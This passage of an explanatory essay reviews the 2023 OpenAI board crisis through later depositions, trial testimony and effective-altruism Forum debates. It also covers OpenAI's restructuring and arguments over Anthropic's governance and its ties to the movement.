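Sutskever also testified in the deposition that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A call with Dario and Daniela Amodei followed. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as far more supportive, Toner most of all, though when pressed he said only that none had been against it.

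Toner publicly denied this, writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that the other directors had not supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. The same article reports that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the approach.

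The episode matters to the Forum's debate because of Toner's links, through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, to the Amodeis. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about each link. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the board fired Altman in order to hand OpenAI to a rival with friends in the movement, which would have been a far worse motive than distrust of him. Sutskever testified that the proposal came after the firing, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company. He had wanted Altman out for at least a year, and he opposed any merger. Toner's denial does not dispute that the call took place, but she and Sutskever remember differently who arranged it and how warmly the other directors received the idea, and their recollections are the only evidence on those points.

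### Testimony and verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty.

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner, in video testimony, described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. She said that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in her. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events", and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

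Both women were defending their own decision, so evidence from people outside the board that fired Altman carries extra weight. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Sutskever's memo had included what appears to be the same incident, but he knew of it only through her, so her testimony provided a first-hand account of one of his second-hand charges. It also lends some support to Toner's complaint about safety processes, although it concerns what Altman told an executive, not what he told the board.

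Shivon Zilis, who had left the board months before the firing and had no known role in EA, also said that several incidents had made her worry about Altman's candour. She gave a weaker example, her unease about a proposed deal with Helion, a fusion energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, notes that both men disclosed their interest and did not vote. Zilis was also the mother of four of Musk's children.

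Altman denied the accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, and he expressed regret for what he called "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". He also criticised how the board had removed him, ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, which KTVU reported were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. The court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they were right to fire him, so the verdict supports neither side of the Forum's argument.

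Forum users followed the crisis almost hour by hour in 2023 but seem to have discussed the deposition and the trial very little. Someone posted a transcript of the deposition on LessWrong, where one reader was most surprised that Sutskever did not know who was paying his lawyers.

### The November judgements in hindsight

During the crisis, SiebeRozendal said he would be surprised if the board had no reasons, while titotal suspected that the directors had acted without "any ammunition". SiebeRozendal was right and titotal was wrong, since the directors had Sutskever's memo and their own experience of Altman. The user who guessed that Sutskever, not the EA-linked directors, had started the affair was nearly right. Lukas_Gloor came even closer by imagining a chief executive who always had a plausible excuse. Toner's description of Altman six months later closely resembles this, though it is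 still one side's account.

Titotal had criticised the board for failing to prepare its partners, and Fermi–Dirac Distribution had criticised it for failing to think two steps ahead. WilmerHale and Sutskever both later supported these criticisms of the board's competence. Their findings make it harder to defend Pablo's view that the charge of gross unprofessionalism looked wrong, though whether "grossly" is the right word remains a matter of judgement. The later evidence counts most strongly against the theory that the directors provoked the crisis on purpose to bargain for a safer board, because they did not expect a crisis.

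Andrewpei had welcomed the firing, provided the board thought Altman was taking OpenAI in an unsafe direction. WilmerHale's findings are evidence against that motive, but Toner's account suggests that distrust of Altman and concern about safety were harder to separate than this condition implied. The later evidence supports Kevin Lacker's comparison with Bankman-Fried only on the agreed point that the board was careless, and no witness described the directors as seeking money.

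Nobody has put each charge against Altman to him and to the people who were there and published the result, as the board should have done before it voted. WilmerHale may have come close, but its report is still private. It is also impossible to know whether the firing would have lasted if the directors had told the staff on the first day what Toner told a podcast in May 2024. Many employees had a large financial stake in Altman's return and might have signed the letter anyway.

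## What the crisis taught about seeking influence inside AI companies

For years, part of the EA movement had tried to make AI companies safer from within, through board seats, jobs, grants and friendly relations. At OpenAI, this strategy ended in defeat for the EA-linked directors. On 2 December 2023, in Salter's thread, Wei Dai suggested (17 karma) that EA had tried to "play politics" with Altman and done it badly. In Wei Dai's account, the movement had backed him with money and credibility without good grounds for trusting him and had mostly refrained from criticising OpenAI, and then the board had fired him without warning. Wei Dai was unsure whether EAs should now play politics better or stick more closely to principle, and thought they might simply have been in a weak position.

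### Whether EA held a weak hand

In a reply that reached 117 karma, the writer gwern argued that people who asked how EAs had let Altman take over OpenAI had the history backwards, since Altman had given EAs whatever power they had over him. He had co-founded OpenAI, voted for its directors and overseen the design of the for-profit company, including the rules that let the board dismiss him. He had also turned down equity. Open Philanthropy had a board seat only because Altman offered one, and he could have covered its $30 million himself.

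On gwern's account, Altman was sincere when he gave up power over OpenAI. In 2018 and 2019 the company was running out of cash, and nobody in the field would have believed that it could soon be worth more than $90 billion. Once OpenAI succeeded, the restraints became inconvenient, and Altman persuaded himself that the mission needed him in full control. He tried to take power back quietly because the legal terms gave him no open way to do it. His earlier sincerity would explain why the directors trusted him for so long, since people who are scheming for power don't usually start by giving it up. Gwern concluded that the EA-linked directors could have done "not much, really".

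Wei Dai disagreed and offered two guesses about Altman's motives, both of which the directors could have tested early. Altman might have distrusted his future self and wanted a board that could restrain him, or giving power to EAs might have raised his status at first and later lowered it. If the first guess was right, the directors could have asked him for stronger safeguards, hired advisers who knew corporate politics, and got him to say publicly why he wanted a board that could remove him. If the second was right, they could have used speeches and articles to make caution more rewarding for him.

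Wei Dai's other suggestions didn't require knowing what Altman was thinking. EAs could have declined to back him, or backed him on the public condition that they remained free to criticise OpenAI. The board could also have adopted a policy allowing past and present employees to criticise OpenAI openly, so that the public would know why Anthropic's founders had left. Later events supported this last suggestion most. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been using severance agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it, and the company then backed down. Directors who depended on the chief executive for information would clearly have benefited from employees who could speak freely.

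Ryan Carey disputed gwern's history. He thought Dario Amodei and others had probably helped design the structure, and that Altman had never given "doomers", the thread's word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, anything close to a board majority. They got one only because two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Linch replied that the departed directors might not have backed Altman either. Altman had reportedly pushed Reid Hoffman out, Will Hurd had proposed strict rules for AI as a presidential candidate, and Shivon Zilis was close to Musk. Linch thought it over 50 per cent likely that at least one of them would have opposed removing Toner, but noted that firing Altman in return was a much bigger step.

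Gwern answered Carey by counting directors. On a list for 2021, he found five on the EA side and at most five on Altman's, although he suspected an error in the list. Habryka pointed to a likely error, saying he was fairly confident that Toner had replaced Karnofsky. Loeber explains that the tax filing behind the list names everyone who served at any point in the year. Without Karnofsky, gwern's EA bloc shrinks to four of nine directors, and it is doubtful that two of those four, Zilis and D'Angelo, belong in it.

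Carey also doubted that Altman knew whom he was empowering. If Altman believed he was filling the board with loyal people, he didn't knowingly give his power away. Carey remembered Sutskever in about 2018 as thrilled by the prospect of building AGI and not much worried about safety, but Gwern, who had talked to Sutskever for a few hours in about 2017, didn't remember him dismissing the dangers. Neither recollection explains Sutskever's vote, since Sutskever's memo to the directors was mainly about Altman's honesty and management. Linch had suggested sorting the directors by how much freedom they would allow Altman instead of by how much they feared AI, and the later testimony fits that division better.

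Gwern's argument is stronger on the hand than on the play, since a weak hand doesn't excuse the directors' haste or their silence.

### What the $30 million bought

Forum users had already argued about the money in the thread on Open Philanthropy's board seat, which seems to predate the crisis because nobody in it mentions the firing. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's backer, commented there and had discussed the seat with Karnofsky. He thought critics wrongly believed that OpenAI might not have existed without the $30 million grant, a probability he put at effectively zero. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors before 2019, or its other donors might have given more.

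One user replied that most critics thought the grant had sped OpenAI up, not that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. The user added that a board seat seemed like a lot to give up, so OpenAI presumably had no easier way to raise the money. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to major investors, and that Altman had treated the seat more as a friendly invitation than a sale.

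Another user compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. On those invented numbers, $30 million buys about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. The user conceded that the grant would make little difference if OpenAI had much more money available elsewhere. Moskovitz thought it did, because its original backers, including Musk, had promised up to $1 billion. He also thought the analogy was bad, because a research lab whose board he had sat on kept raising money on smaller signs of progress.

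Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have existed anyway. He was also "quite skeptical" that the grant had accelerated AI, but his case for that is weaker. After Musk left in 2018, OpenAI ran short of cash, by gwern's account, so the promised billion was less dependable than it sounds and the later grant payments came during that shortage.

The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. One user pointed out in 2024 that the 80,000 Hours job board was still promoting OpenAI jobs unrelated to safety in 2021. A user in the grant thread, however, recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement stopped her from describing. Outsiders therefore can't weigh those changes against the drawbacks.

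### Friendliness or pressure

After the crisis, *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback*, a Forum post that received 86 karma, argued that friendliness had failed. Its author, whose job involved being a friendly face of AI safety, wrote that advocates had bet tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade on the belief that board seats would give them influence. In the author's view, Altman, Microsoft and the staff had all got their way by being willing to use some coercion, and safety advocates needed some power of their own. The post proposed an open letter about Altman's conduct, an investigation of the allegations against him, and quiet encouragement of government scrutiny. The author also planned "gentle but probing" conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter.

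A Forum user warned that Altman had just outmaneuvered two senior EAs and could do it again, so advocates should start with easier fights. The same user found some of the proposals aggressive and thought the author should say so. Another replied that the two had lost inside OpenAI, where Microsoft's profits and employees' careers were at stake, and that politicians had different incentives. On LessWrong, one reader objected that planning a campaign in public reveals the plans to the opponent. Others doubted that the dispute had been about safety, and one couldn't tell who had won, because Altman had lost his board seat and faced an investigation.

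Altman regained his board seat within four months. The doubts about the post's premise were better founded. The post said the crisis began when Altman tried to purge the board of safety advocates, but by Toner's account the directors were already discussing his dismissal when he tried to remove her.

Some users drew a more general lesson from the crisis. One wrote that a plan which needs a few people to resist money, power and fame "rests on awfully shaky ground", and that EAs were too ready to think one another immune. This user suggested asking in advance what would happen if the key people went bad, and being especially unsure of people in their twenties and thirties, who have had little time to show how they handle power. Another user asked which beliefs recent events had actually refuted, saying that most EAs would have agreed with all of this in 2015. The first user replied that what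 mattered was how much weight EAs had given these ideas.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who considers himself part of the movement, argued against learning much from any single event. After FTX, he wrote, people told EAs to call out a deceptive chief executive before they had firm proof, to insist on strong boards, and to keep quiet in a scandal until a lawyer advised speaking. After OpenAI, people told them to accuse nobody without firm proof, to beware of strong boards, and to give their side immediately. He argued that anyone who changes course completely after each disaster will swing between opposite mistakes, and that good judgement comes from seeing the outcomes of many cases. A Forum user called his account of the criticism EA had faced an "annoying strawman" but preferred the rest of the essay.

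The complaint is partly fair. It makes sense for people suspected of fraud to stay silent and for directors who need their staff's support to explain themselves, so the two lessons don't conflict. Alexander is right that one failed firing is little evidence about how often boards should fire people. But one case was enough to show that employees and investors could reverse a lawful decision by OpenAI's board.

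### Control of OpenAI after the crisis

Toner and McCauley took up that problem in their Economist article in May 2024. They had hoped that OpenAI could govern itself, but their time on the board convinced them that self-governance can't reliably withstand the profit motive. They wanted governments to regulate. Their argument applies to any AI company with investors to satisfy, even one whose leaders have good intentions.

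In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have sidelined the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware opposed the plan, and OpenAI agreed to different terms in October 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, writes that the power over directors comes from a special class of share, so the Foundation would keep that power even if it sold its stake.

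The public also lost an arrangement that would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, and left the nonprofit to govern that AGI for everyone's benefit. Microsoft now keeps its rights until 2032, and OpenAI can sell AGI like any other product.

The new terms give state officials a way to enforce the mission, which the 2023 board lacked. They do less to address the employee opposition that defeated that board, because a special share doesn't make employees accept a CEO's dismissal. The directors' independence is also in doubt. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

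The outcome supports the Forum user who thought politicians would be harder for Altman to beat than directors. A lawyer whose group had campaigned against the first plan said public pressure gave the attorneys general the confidence to act. He had an interest in believing this, but OpenAI did have to give up a plan that its own board had not stopped.

Attempts to influence AI companies from inside also continued. Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his joining was not an endorsement and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify. This partly addresses the old worry that safety-minded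 directors lend a company credibility. *OpenAI Report Card* gave the appointment less credit, because OpenAI had promised to add a director who served only on the nonprofit's board and appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

### The same argument about Anthropic

Some Forum users were uneasy about Anthropic before the crisis. In a comment on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, a post written before the company released its first public model, one user worried that newcomers to AI safety trusted Anthropic by default because of its association with EA. The OpenAI crisis therefore can't have caused all of the later disputes.

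The most popular attack was burner2's (2025) *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (March, 319 karma), whose title echoed the OpenAI board's statement about Altman. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had told *Wired* that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, had said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was not a theme there. Burner2 called it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to EA. Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, had just joined it, several of the movement's largest funders had invested in it early on, and the people then overseeing its mission included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

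Lorenzo Buonanno defended the two women (55 karma). He wrote that much of the evidence was over ten years old and that people outside EA also give to charity. He added that a lapsed Catholic who had founded a company with some Catholic investors and employees could honestly say it was not a Catholic company. Burner2 replied that the quotations gave a false impression even if literally true, because readers would imagine a company like Google, where a few employees happen to be EAs. RavenclawPrefect, an Anthropic employee who identifies as an EA, also found the quotations misleading in isolation, but thought it very hard to come across well when a journalist is looking for a person's most damning remarks. In January 2026 Askell said that her statement was true and had been part of a much longer and better explanation.

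Askell's remark is more defensible than Amodei's because Askell acknowledged that EAs worked at Anthropic. Amodei said she was no expert on effective altruism, though her husband had run the movement's main AI funder. A user called Buck pointed out that marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert. Two short quotations are also weak evidence that Anthropic had a policy of being evasive. The user Yarrow made this objection to the post's title.

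Neel Nanda (51 karma) wrote that many people in AI and technology thought badly of EA, partly because they believed, wrongly in his view, that Altman was fired in 2023 for EA reasons. That reputation would give an AI company a reason to keep its distance from EA, but Nanda did not claim to know Amodei's reasons.

OpenAI's EA-linked directors held no equity, but Ozzie Gooen estimated that EA-aligned people might own $5 billion to $30 billion or more of Anthropic. He thought they might have more power there than the rest of EA combined. Jason replied that this gave the movement a conflict of interest, because EAs who hoped for some of that money might go easy on Anthropic or be too hard on OpenAI, and outsiders would have reason to discount what they said about either company.

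Jason also thought users were relying too much on EA values to protect Anthropic's leaders from corruption. He compared those values to a flu vaccine, which is worth having but often fails, and thought people were treating them as if they were as reliable as the measles vaccine. Lukas_Gloor was more hopeful. He thought FTX had shown the importance of choosing honest leaders, and he didn't want to conclude that criticising from the sidelines was the best EAs could do. Others still chose to work inside AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

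A long Forum post in December 2025 argued that Anthropic's leaders had let early investors, including Moskovitz, believe that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and had then done so from 2024. It also accused them of quietly weakening safety commitments and lobbying against regulation. The author warned that the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its mission, might be unable to dismiss the chief executive, which would make them weaker than OpenAI's board had been. Whether they had that power depended on an agreement the author had not seen. The author also suggested that investors' informal power had contributed to the OpenAI board's defeat, and saw the same danger at Anthropic.

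In related discussions on LessWrong, an OpenAI employee replied that revising their views in a fast-changing field doesn't make leaders untrustworthy. Another commenter doubted that a long deception could happen at a company full of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. Such employees are a safeguard, but OpenAI's staff had also included many people who cared about its mission, and nearly all of them sided with Altman. To address this problem, one commenter proposed that Dario Amodei tell his staff that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees shouldn't undermine them either, because the staff's loyalty was a major source of his power.

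Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", which is close to the bet Jason had warned EAs against.
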